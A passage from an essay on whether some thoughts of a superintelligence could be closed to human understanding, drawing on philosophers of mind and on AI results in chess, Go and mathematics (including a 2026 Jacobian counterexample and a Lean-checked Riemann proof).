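The argument depends on the third step, which is doubtful. Quantum physicists use concepts that aren't small versions of anything they have seen. McGinn admits that our mathematical concepts don't seem to come from the senses or from looking inward. He suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way, including its concepts of the brain, might solve the problem easily. But if people can already form some concepts this way, it is hard to see why they could never form the one they need here. Researchers can also study brain recordings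 together with people's reports of their experiences, while McGinn mostly considers each kind of evidence separately. He would reply that a concept taken from either kind can't connect the two.

### Spiders, birds and democracy

There is a more general argument for closure, which doesn't depend on consciousness. It goes like this:

1. Every other species has a brain that prevents it from forming some concepts.
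2. Humans are a species with a particular brain, which evolved to deal with particular problems.
3. So there are probably concepts that humans can't form either.

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber points out that our minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, including ones our ancestors needed to eat or avoid. Very small things behave differently. It would be surprising if a mind with this history could represent everything.

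In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) agrees that spiders can't think about fishing and birds can't think about democracy. But he calls the argument that human minds must be closed to some thoughts in the same way "pseudo-biological", because it leaves out the most important biological fact, that humans have language, which lets each brain benefit from the work of all the others. Dennett compares words to a pair of scissors, which took intelligence to design and makes its user more capable. Almost anyone today can understand ideas that were unthinkable for the geniuses of their grandparents' generation, though brains have hardly changed. He therefore considers a comparison between human and bird brains almost irrelevant.

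This weakens the argument considerably, since the species in the first premise all lack language. But someone still has to be able to understand each new concept. A thousand people can share the work on a long proof, but at least one of them must be able to follow each idea in it. How much language helps a mind also depends on the brain, as the bonobo with the symbol keyboard showed. Dennett gives us reason to think that any limit on human understanding is far beyond an ape's, but not that humans have no limit.

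Dennett has also argued that humans, unlike animals, can understand the questions. A monkey can't work out what an electron is, and it isn't even puzzled, because the question never occurs to it. People understand the questions about consciousness and free will well enough to know what puzzles them.

McGinn imagines a mind that can ask a question but never understand the answer. It works as David Hume thought ours did, so all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived, and it could never form the concept of an atom. It could still notice, for example, that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation. McGinn adds that children are often in this position for a while. An adult with a severe intellectual disability may also ask why the sky is blue and never be able to follow the answer.

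So understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer, though it is an encouraging sign. It is also no evidence about questions that nobody can ask. If such questions exist, they would not puzzle us, just as electrons do not puzzle a monkey.

### Theories that never feel right

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of understanding. One is having a true theory, meaning a connected set of ideas that fits the facts. The other is feeling that one has grasped the theory. They call the permanent lack of a true theory representational closure, and the permanent lack of that feeling psychological closure. People can have either kind of understanding without the other.

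| Can we reach the true theory? | Do we have a theory that makes intuitive sense? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The heart pumps blood |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| No | Yes, but a false one | What McGinn thinks of existing theories of consciousness |
| No | No | What McGinn thinks awaits anyone who isn't fooled by them |

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, which people often describe as being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can still write down Schrödinger's equation, which describes how such particles behave, and use it to make accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry think a theory of consciousness could also be something we can state and use without finding it intuitive. McGinn writes of a sense of miracle and deep bafflement, but bafflement shows at most that the true theory will feel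 strange when we find it.

The ideas people find strange also change over time. Vlerick and Boudry quote the observation that people once found it just as hard to believe that the earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats our bafflement as proof that a problem is closed to us. It isn't quite fair to McGinn, whose third step is about which concepts we can form, not how a theory would feel to us. Vlerick and Boudry admit in a note that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

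Their reply also leaves a difficulty about tools, which extend the mind only as far as the person using them can tell what the results mean. Physicists can apply Schrödinger's equation to new cases and explain what each part of it does. But suppose an AI produced an equation with ten million terms that perfectly predicted people's experiences from their brain activity. Scientists could store and use it without any idea why it worked. They would have the true theory in one sense, but they would lack the connected set of ideas that Vlerick and Boudry require, and nobody would be following the AI's thought.

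### A fact nobody can state

A sceptic may reasonably ask for an example of a thought that humans can't have, but nobody can give one, because stating the thought would mean having it.

Hofweber doesn't think this matters much, because we can have good reason to believe that things of some kind exist without being able to produce one. For instance, London has more people than anyone has hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs, though nobody could say which two. We can also give examples of facts that other creatures can't represent. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Beings as far above us as we are above bees could give similar examples about us. Hofweber adds that the facts we can't represent would be there even if no such beings existed.

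Hofweber separates limits of size from limits of kind. The earth has about 10²⁴ grains of sand, so a full list of the distances between every two grains would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ entries. Nobody will ever state the whole list, but each entry is simple, and a person with unlimited time and memory could state them all. He calls such a fact de facto ineffable. A completely ineffable fact is one we couldn't state or think even with unlimited time and memory.

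By his test, a fact is completely ineffable, or beyond us in principle, if an alien that knew it and had mastered our language could never explain it to us, however hard it tried. Such an alien's help is close to the strictest kind of help without surgery, which is a teacher who understands the matter better than any human.

One argument that looks like a mathematical proof fails this test. All the possible sentences of a human language would fit in a single numbered list, because each is a finite string of letters. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers (the numbers with decimal expansions, including endless ones). So there must be more facts about real numbers than there are sentences to state them. But if the alien had a particular number in mind, it could name the number, and we could then say that the number is a real number. Lacking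 names for some numbers doesn't limit the kinds of thing we can think.

Hofweber thinks the more serious worry is missing structure. In our simplest sentences, we say that a thing has a property, as in "the road is wet". In "the road is wet because it rained", the word "because" joins two whole sentences, and we can't obviously replace it with the name of another object or property. If we sometimes need structure beyond objects and properties, human languages may lack some of it. A mind without anything like "because" could know that it rained and that the road is wet, but miss how the two are connected. We might be missing other connections in the same way.

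If this is right, some thoughts would be closed to us because our minds are different in kind. But children learn the word "because" by hearing people use it, and an alien could try to teach us its extra connectives the same way, with thousands of examples. Hofweber's argument gives us reason to suspect that this might fail, but we can't tell in advance.

### People with a mental age of nine

Donald Davidson argued in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of thoughts beyond our language is confused. Suppose some creatures make noises that nobody could translate into our language, even in part. Davidson asks what reason we could have to call those noises a language. To treat them as speech, we have to work out what the creatures believe and what they mean, and we can do this only by assuming that they are right about most ordinary things. If they make a certain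 noise whenever it rains, we guess that it means "it's raining". Once we have made enough guesses like this, we have begun to translate, but if we can't make any, we have no evidence that the creatures are saying anything.

Davidson rejects the objection that their sentences could be true even though we can't translate them. He argues that we understand truth, as applied to a language, only through translation. For example, we understand what it is for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" to be true because we know that it is true if snow is white, and saying this translates it.

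In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies with an example. Some people never develop past a mental age of nine, and can't come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Nagel imagines a world in which everyone is like this. They could talk and know a good deal, and one of them might wonder whether some truths were beyond their understanding. Another could answer with Davidson's argument, but would be wrong, because Gödel's theorem would still be true. Nagel then supposes that there are higher beings who are related to us as we are to these people. They could truly say that there are things we can't conceive of. If the higher beings didn't exist, the rest of the world would be the same, so we still couldn't conceive of those things.

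Nagel's example doesn't refute everything Davidson says. We could translate everything the people in Nagel's world say, although they couldn't translate everything we say. Davidson also argued against partial failures of translation. He thought that when we find a difference, we can never firmly decide whether the others have different concepts or just different beliefs. But someone who learns Gödel's theorem gains much more than a belief, so Davidson's argument is hard to accept in the case of the nine-year-olds.

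A superintelligence would be in our position in Nagel's example, because it could presumably speak English. We wouldn't doubt that it had thoughts, since it could tell us most of them, and it could say that it had others it couldn't get across. Davidson's argument against wholly untranslatable languages wouldn't apply.

If an AI told us that we could not understand a thought, we would still have to decide whether to believe it. A poor teacher would say the same thing, and so would a machine that was hiding its reasons. Nagel's example shows that closure makes sense and happens to some people, but leaves open whether it happens to everyone, including adults of ordinary ability.

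### How the world looks to the integers

If there are facts we can't state, it is odd that we never run into them. Hofweber remarks that nobody opens a door and finds something inside that is plainly beyond description. Scientists rarely report that the answer to a question is just beyond what humans can think.

He explains this with arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two integers (whole numbers, including zero and the negatives) always gives another integer. Imagine that the integers could think, and had words only for themselves and these three operations. Every calculation they could write down would have an answer they could write down too, so it would seem obvious to them that integers are all there is. But there are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1, which they would discover only if they could divide.

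Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis is that the facts humans can represent may be like the integers. (An "algebra" is a collection of things together with operations on them.) Adding or multiplying integers always gives another integer, even though most numbers are not integers. Similarly, if we can represent an event, we can usually represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can usually represent its explanation. Our questions would therefore rarely lead us to facts we can't represent, even if such facts make up most of reality.

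If the hypothesis is true, people will nearly always be able to state the answers to the questions they can ask, so Dennett can't use their success as evidence against closure. The hypothesis doesn't fit McGinn's example well, though. In his example, we can represent consciousness but not its explanation, and the hypothesis implies that such cases are rare.

Hofweber's imagined integers have no variables, the *x*'s and *y*'s of school algebra, so they can't ask which number gives 1 when doubled. If they could, they would notice that none of them does, and might start to suspect that they were missing something. Mathematicians once knew of no number that gave −1 when squared, but in the sixteenth century some of them began to calculate as if there were one. These imaginary numbers turned out to be extremely useful. So humans can sometimes find and fill a gap in their own concepts, which the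 integers can't, but this doesn't show that we could find every gap this way.

In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), Hofweber concludes that the sub-algebra hypothesis supports humility about metaphysics but not about ordinary inquiry. We should be less sure about whether the natural world is all there is, but not about everyday questions such as who ate the apple. By the same reasoning, an AI with thoughts closed to us might have little practical use for them. If an AI cured a disease by acting on a cause that no human could represent, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

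After building this case, Hofweber rejects it because he thinks it depends on a mistake about how we talk about facts. From "my daughter wants a unicorn" we can infer "she wants something", although there are no unicorns. So "something" doesn't always refer to a thing that exists. Hofweber thinks "every fact" works in a similar way. When we say that humans can state every fact, we are summing up an endless list of claims, not describing a collection of facts that exists independently of us. The claims are that humans can state that snow is white, that they can state that seven is odd, and so on for every sentence of our language. Each claim is true, so humans can state every fact. On this view, even aliens with better technology couldn't represent any facts that we can't.

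Hofweber denies that this is a trick, and says it depends on a largely empirical question about how people use such words. It is still hard to feel reassured, because creatures whose language had no word like "because" could make the same list from their own sentences and conclude that they could state every fact. Hofweber could reply that "every fact" would mean something different in their language. But then it might mean something different in a superintelligence's language too, and the superintelligence could be as far ahead of us as we are of those creatures.

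Hofweber (2023) defends a version of the view at book length in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*. He argues that our minds constrain the totality of facts, but that things exist independently of us. In a review, Matti Eklund (2025) calls the book impressive and notes that its case rests mainly on a linguistic argument.

### Explanations that are too long

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues for closure in the case of AI, claiming that some decisions by advanced systems will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects loans by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. The applicant would learn nothing useful from a list of all hundred with their weights, but an explanation that gave only the two most important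 would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and could have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports this with a fact about compression. There are 1,024 different messages of ten binary digits, but only 1,022 messages of one to nine digits, so no method can shorten every ten-digit message without losing information. Likewise, he argues, no system can shorten the explanation of every decision.

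The compression argument is correct, but it shows only that some explanations will be long. It also expects an explanation to include every detail, a standard that nobody meets. A doctor can explain a patient's fever without describing every cell, and the explanation is good partly because it leaves them out. The argument applies to messages without any pattern, whereas a decision that works well in the real world probably relies on patterns, which people look for in an explanation.

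Yampolskiy also suggests that no human could understand a concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score mostly measures how someone compares with other people. If scores follow the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 would occur about once in 10²³ people, far more than have ever lived. That rarity doesn't establish how hard a concept would have to be to require such a person, or whether any concept is that hard.

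Yampolskiy says people will fail to understand a superintelligence much as a simple computing machine, like the one with ten states, fails at tasks that need unlimited memory. But he concedes that people and the superintelligence would belong to the same class if people had infinite time. An AI that can hold a trillion items in mind, compared with his figure of about seven for a person, would only *seem* to have infinite memory.

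This concession supports a limit on how long an explanation humans can follow. That limit could matter a great deal to someone who is refused a loan and can't follow the explanation, and mathematicians already have proofs that no one has yet understood. But if an explanation is merely too long, only its length keeps us from understanding it, as with the list of distances between grains of sand.

### Millions of words

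In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram asks what might become possible for a brain with 100 trillion nerve cells, about a thousand times as many as a human has. By his figures, a cat has about 100 million and a human about 100 billion, and only the human has a language that can combine words into new sentences. Artificial neural networks seem to have gained new abilities at certain sizes, so a bigger brain might too.

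Wolfram's answer depends on computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. No brain, whatever its size, could avoid this. But every such system has some features that a mind can predict with a shortcut. For example, an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse without following the moon through every second until then. Wolfram calls these shortcuts pockets of reducibility, and thinks our concepts correspond to the pockets we have found and care about.

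A bigger brain could hold more concepts than ours. A human language has about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests a bigger brain might use millions. Some might describe patterns in clouds that we have never bothered to name. Artificial networks can already contain millions of what he calls "emergent concepts", most of which match no human word.

So far, this is a limit of size. Someone who learned ten words a day would know 30,000 in a little over eight years, but would need more than 800 years to learn three million. No one could learn the whole language, but a patient teacher might be able to explain any particular word.

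Wolfram also raises the possibility that a bigger brain would need a fundamentally richer form of language. Dogs can learn "sit" and "fetch", but they can't learn to combine words as we do, and learning more single words wouldn't give them a grammar. If there is something beyond grammar that is as far out of our reach as grammar is for dogs, some thoughts would be closed to us because of a difference in kind. The cause would still be a difference in size, just as a difference in temperature turns water into steam. Wolfram doesn't claim that such a thing exists, and his figures don't make it likely, since elephants' brains have great computing power but elephants have no such language.

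He is fairly hopeful that humans can at least discuss larger minds. We are better placed to understand one than a cat is to understand algebra, because we have a general theory of computation. As with the Matrioshka brain, though, we could have such a theory without knowing what the larger mind is thinking.

### Cognitive realms

Two minds could also differ in kind even if no thought is closed to either of them. In *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, asks whether there are ways of thinking that are unlimited in how much they can understand but fundamentally different from one another. He calls them realms, says he doesn't know whether they exist, and describes the essay as especially speculative.

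One of his possible examples is evolution. It has produced eyes and wings, which human engineers would be proud of, but it doesn't seem to have beliefs or concepts. He admits it's doubtful that this counts as thinking.

He also gives reasons why realms might form. The parts of a mind have to work together, so each part comes to suit the others, and small differences can grow. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, players build decks of cards that strengthen one another, so a deck made from halves of two excellent decks will probably be bad. Perhaps two ways of thinking would mix just as poorly, and a person who adopted part of an AI's method would find it useless without the rest.

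On the other hand, all minds face the same limits on what they can infer from evidence and how fast they can compute. These limits may push them towards similar designs. Any mind can also imitate any other, at least in a weaker form. Minds that understand an idea well may, for some ideas, all represent it in the same way.

If realms exist, humans and a superintelligence might differ in kind, but this wouldn't by itself make any fact inaccessible to us, because by definition nothing limits how much a mind in either realm can understand. We might discover the same laws of physics as the AI through different reasoning and still be unable to follow the AI's. That would be a problem for anyone who wanted to check its reasoning before it acted.

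A reader reviewing the essay restates the question in terms of learning. Every learner starts with a range of ideas it can consider. The reviewer asks whether any range is so general that a learner could efficiently translate any other learner's ideas into it, and calls this "a wide open question". "Efficiently" matters because if a translation exists but takes a billion years, the barrier is only one of size.

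The reviewer suspects that people needn't worry much in practice. If humans invent a new way of learning, they must have been able to think of it, which suggests that they can translate its ideas into their own. This is plausible for a method that someone works out on paper, but less so for one found by trial and error, which can succeed without any understanding, as it did when the human brain evolved.

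## What human experts have learned from stronger systems

Computers outperform the best human experts in chess, Go and now parts of mathematics, and the experts have tried to learn from them. If these systems are ahead only in degree, people should be able to gain the same knowledge with enough time and good teaching, except for anything too long to work through or too much to remember. If the systems are ahead in kind, people should be unable to learn some of it, however hard they try.

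Humans could learn plenty from a stronger AI even if it differed from them in kind, just as dogs learn "sit" and "fetch" from people but never learn grammar. The best evidence for a difference in kind would be a result that experts could check and use, but still couldn't follow after years of good teaching.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It never saw a human game, so it may have ideas about chess that people don't. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

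When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these lists between lines of play that AlphaZero selected and lines it rejected, and treated any pattern that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that it described AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and teachable. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples of it and checked whether that version then did better on other examples.

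Four grandmasters chose moves in a set of positions, studied what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

AlphaZero can't explain its concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples and apply them to new positions on their own. Their improvement is therefore a sign that they learned something. But with only four players, it is hard to tell how much they improved because of the lessons and how much because they got used to the unusual positions.

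The study also could not have found a concept that humans are unable to learn, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn from examples. The grandmasters saw only concepts that were likely to be teachable. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't show how many.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals watching, and some thought it was a mistake. "Move 37" has become shorthand for a machine's good idea that no expert would have had. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that mathematics has now had its own Move 37.

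Go players had much longer to learn from their machines than the four grandmasters did. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often tried moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

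Go teachers used to warn beginners against invading a corner early in the game, but professionals now do it routinely because the programs do. Some of this learning may be memory. A player can memorise a program's usual openings and score well for the first few dozen moves without knowing why they are good. But an opponent can leave the memorised line at any point, and the player then needs some idea of what the moves were for.

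Professionals still lose to the programs. They would be expected to lose even if the remaining gap is only one of degree, because a player who understands a move after seeing what it leads to may not have been able to calculate that far during the game. They could also be losing because the programs have some concept that no player has picked up. Game results can't distinguish between these explanations.

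### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics is a better place to look, because a result comes with an argument people can try to follow. Two results from 2026 are near opposite extremes.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point to another using only addition and multiplication. At every point, a number called the Jacobian gives the factor by which the map stretches small volumes, with a minus sign if the map turns them into their mirror image. If the Jacobian isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*).

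Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed this in 1939, and mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it. 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, tells how it fell. On 19 July 2026, the night of the football World Cup final, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, was discussing the conjecture with his friend Akhil Mathew. Mathew asked whether there might be a counterexample, and Alpöge passed the question to Anthropic's model Claude Fable. It found a map that sends the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the three formulas are:

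P = u³z + uy²(1 + 3u)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the Jacobian conjecture implies that the map can be undone. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), and no inverse could send that point back to all three.

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check this. For the second point, xy = −3/2, so u and 1 + 3u both equal −1/2. Then P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, Q = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Confirming that the Jacobian is always −2 takes longer but is routine for a mathematics student.

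A little more algebra shows why two of the points give the same result. When R is zero but x isn't, the long formulas shrink to P = u(1 + u)/x² and Q = (2 + 4u)/x. If u is −1/2, Q is zero and P is −1/(4x²), which is the same for x = 1 and x = −1 because squaring x removes its sign.

Alpöge announced the map, a counterexample that people had failed to find for 87 years, on 20 July. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, published his explanation of it the next day. The machine was clearly ahead at discovery in this case, but humans had no special difficulty following the result and beginning to explain it.

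### Fluids that blow up

Other results took longer to follow. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that a smooth outside force can make solutions to some equations of fluid motion "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Their cases included the three-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

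A language model had supplied much of the argument. Buckmaster thought the first version it wrote was the worst proof he had ever read. A computer check in Lean confirmed the proof on 22 August, and the two then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by telephone. The method repeatedly adds small, rapid waves to a flow, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each new set until those waves dominate. So within a few weeks, at least two people understood a badly written machine proof well enough for one of them to explain its main ideas.

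On 20 November, Tao listed three further results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ordered by how well people had digested them. The first was a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. The second proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its strategy was clear enough, with a computer finding an approximate solution that blows up and standard methods turning it into an exact one, but it still needed a proper write-up. The third was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only in Lean.

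### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which contains detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero have a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the distribution of the primes always stays close to what mathematicians expect.

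Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude, which by his account "far outpaced" him near the end. On 20 November he released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. The release contained 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code, but no paper explaining the argument.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is the standard library of mathematics written in Lean. The certification relied on four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, two separate tools confirmed that the files proved exactly that version, and several independent programs checked the logic. Some of these programs have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

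The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, but at the time nobody understood how. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł complaining that the real object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

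Press reports disagree about how long the argument would be if written out, and the confusion began with Alpöge. In his announcement, he wrote that he had amused himself by getting Claude to write it out and had reached more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge called this figure a "joke" on X three days later. Alpöge said he had aimed for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

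Neither number is a good measure of how hard the ideas are. Alpöge mentioned that Theorem 1 of Claude's version began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

### What people have understood so far

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it has about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one, and that the compact edition passed every check. At 40 lines to a page, the original would fill 425,000 pages, the readable edition 7,500 and the compact one 1,900. Even the readable edition is less than a fiftieth as long as the original, so nearly all of the original's length had nothing to do with the theorem's difficulty.

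The proof's general plan is also becoming clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that appeared within days, divides the argument into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two transformations that mathematicians understand well.

The hard estimate concerns certain weighted totals over the primes up to a number x. The proof shows that, over long stretches of numbers, these totals stay below a bound that grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part of 0.6, the totals would swing by amounts that grow roughly like x to the power 0.6, and they would eventually exceed the bound. The same reasoning rules out any zero with a real part greater than ½. The zeta function's symmetry pairs any zero on one side of ½ with a zero on the other, so no zero can have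 a smaller real part either.

An educated person can follow this outline, but it takes the ceiling for granted. The proof establishes the ceiling using chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For numbers around a trillion, that is about a million lifts in a row. A long chain can still be easy to understand. People can see how the Tower of Hanoi works without making every move, because the same rule applies each time. We won't know whether these chains can be understood in the same way until somebody can explain why the ceiling holds.

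Rubinstein, with the help of several AI models, wrote a 164-page guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the day after the announcement, and had expanded it to 265 pages a day later. The guide deduces the hypothesis from an inequality that provides the ceiling, then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the classical language of number theory. It doesn't prove any of them outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

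The following day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter derivation, building on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It needs the totals only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) and puts the remaining difficulty into a single estimate, but it doesn't derive the arithmetic bound that this estimate requires. So neither Rubinstein nor Holtz can yet explain the hard part, though both can explain how the conclusion follows from it.

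### A map of five proofs

Another obstacle may be breadth. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tests a claim he had heard from mathematicians, that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human ones do. He compares five proofs written in Lean. AI helped find two of them, the Riemann proof and an earlier one from OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations. Humans found the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

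Zador used Claude to sort about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, and then to assign each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. The Riemann proof was the broadest of the five proofs. It scored 12 on a measure that equals the number of fields if a proof's steps are spread evenly among them, and is lower if most steps fall in a few. Zador also counted a link each time one step of a proof used another. In the Riemann proof, 29% of links joined different fields, the highest share of the five.

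Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the whole map came from automatic analysis of text and code. He also sorted the steps of the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than the rest. A map of a proof made up mostly of unnecessary material may partly reflect detours, so it would be worth mapping Sernau's version too.

Zador thinks the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. This surprised many people. He recalls that in March 2026, Tao expected a problem like this to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, Tao still thought the problem was beyond AI. The proof may fit the second half of Tao's March forecast, since it crosses so many fields that it could contain such a connection.

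Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which won at chess by searching much further ahead than a human could. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof is a search through a tree of possible arguments. If this is right, the AI is ahead in degree. But the search can't have been blind, because even with only ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ arguments of a hundred steps, far too many for any computer to try. Something had to pick out the promising ones. Alpöge says he supplied an early combination of ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then made suggestions that astonished him. Mathematicians would probably learn more from whatever made those suggestions look promising than from the 17 million lines.

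Zador thinks such a proof is unsatisfying because we feel that we understand something only when we have a theory small enough to run in our heads. Newton explained both the moon's orbit and a falling apple with one force, and a person can use that idea without a computer. A theory too big to hold in our heads might predict just as well, but it wouldn't feel like understanding.

On this account, understanding depends on how much a mind can hold at once, so a larger mind might understand a proof that is too big for us. That would be a difference of degree with a threshold. But people can understand a proof without holding all of it in mind. Few mathematicians could do that with Wiles's proof, but they know its main idea, can work through any part they need, and can summarize what each of the other parts does. The Riemann proof will become understandable in the same way if its parts can be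 summarized, even if nobody can ever hold the whole proof in mind.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish between a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, and an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use to make progress. They argue that a genuine proof is both, and that a formally certified answer alone doesn't solve a problem. They wrote this in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and returned to the subject after November in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

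They accept that a computer check gives certainty, but argue that a proof used to give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they could in principle go through the argument themselves. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. With AI, people can now get such a proof without grasping any of those ideas.

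A smaller gap between proof and understanding appeared in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Enayat (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that nobody could realistically read through all the cases, and that philosophers have argued since about whether such a proof explains anything. But Appel and Haken at least knew why they needed the cases and what the computer was doing with each one. Alpöge, by contrast, wrote when he released the Riemann proof that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

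Tao agrees that understanding matters but treats it as a later stage. In his August essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally working it into the standard theory of the field. In the last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao thinks AI can greatly speed up the first two stages, but that the last two are slow and depend on other people. He also warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and one arrived three months later.

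De Toffoli and Duede would say that this result isn't yet a solution, while Tao could call it a verified proof that nobody has digested. They largely agree about what is missing. Tao's description is more useful for deciding whether humans could ever follow the proof, because it doesn't treat a lack of understanding after two weeks as permanent. Nearly every difficult proof is undigested when it is new. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that an undigested proof used to be one that most people hadn't understood yet, and that with AI it can be one that nobody has understood.

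Tao also gives a reason to think that poor teaching is part of the trouble. AI-written mathematics often explains trivial points at length and skims over or even obscures the interesting ones. If the writing improves, it could become too smooth, with hard steps that look as easy as routine ones. Proofs by people are usually rough where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down there. Tao shows a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought.

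An explanation can also describe the wrong argument. Torres describes an October paper that found that the computer-checked Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader could understand the written proof completely and still not know why the Lean proof works.

### Length, breadth or closure

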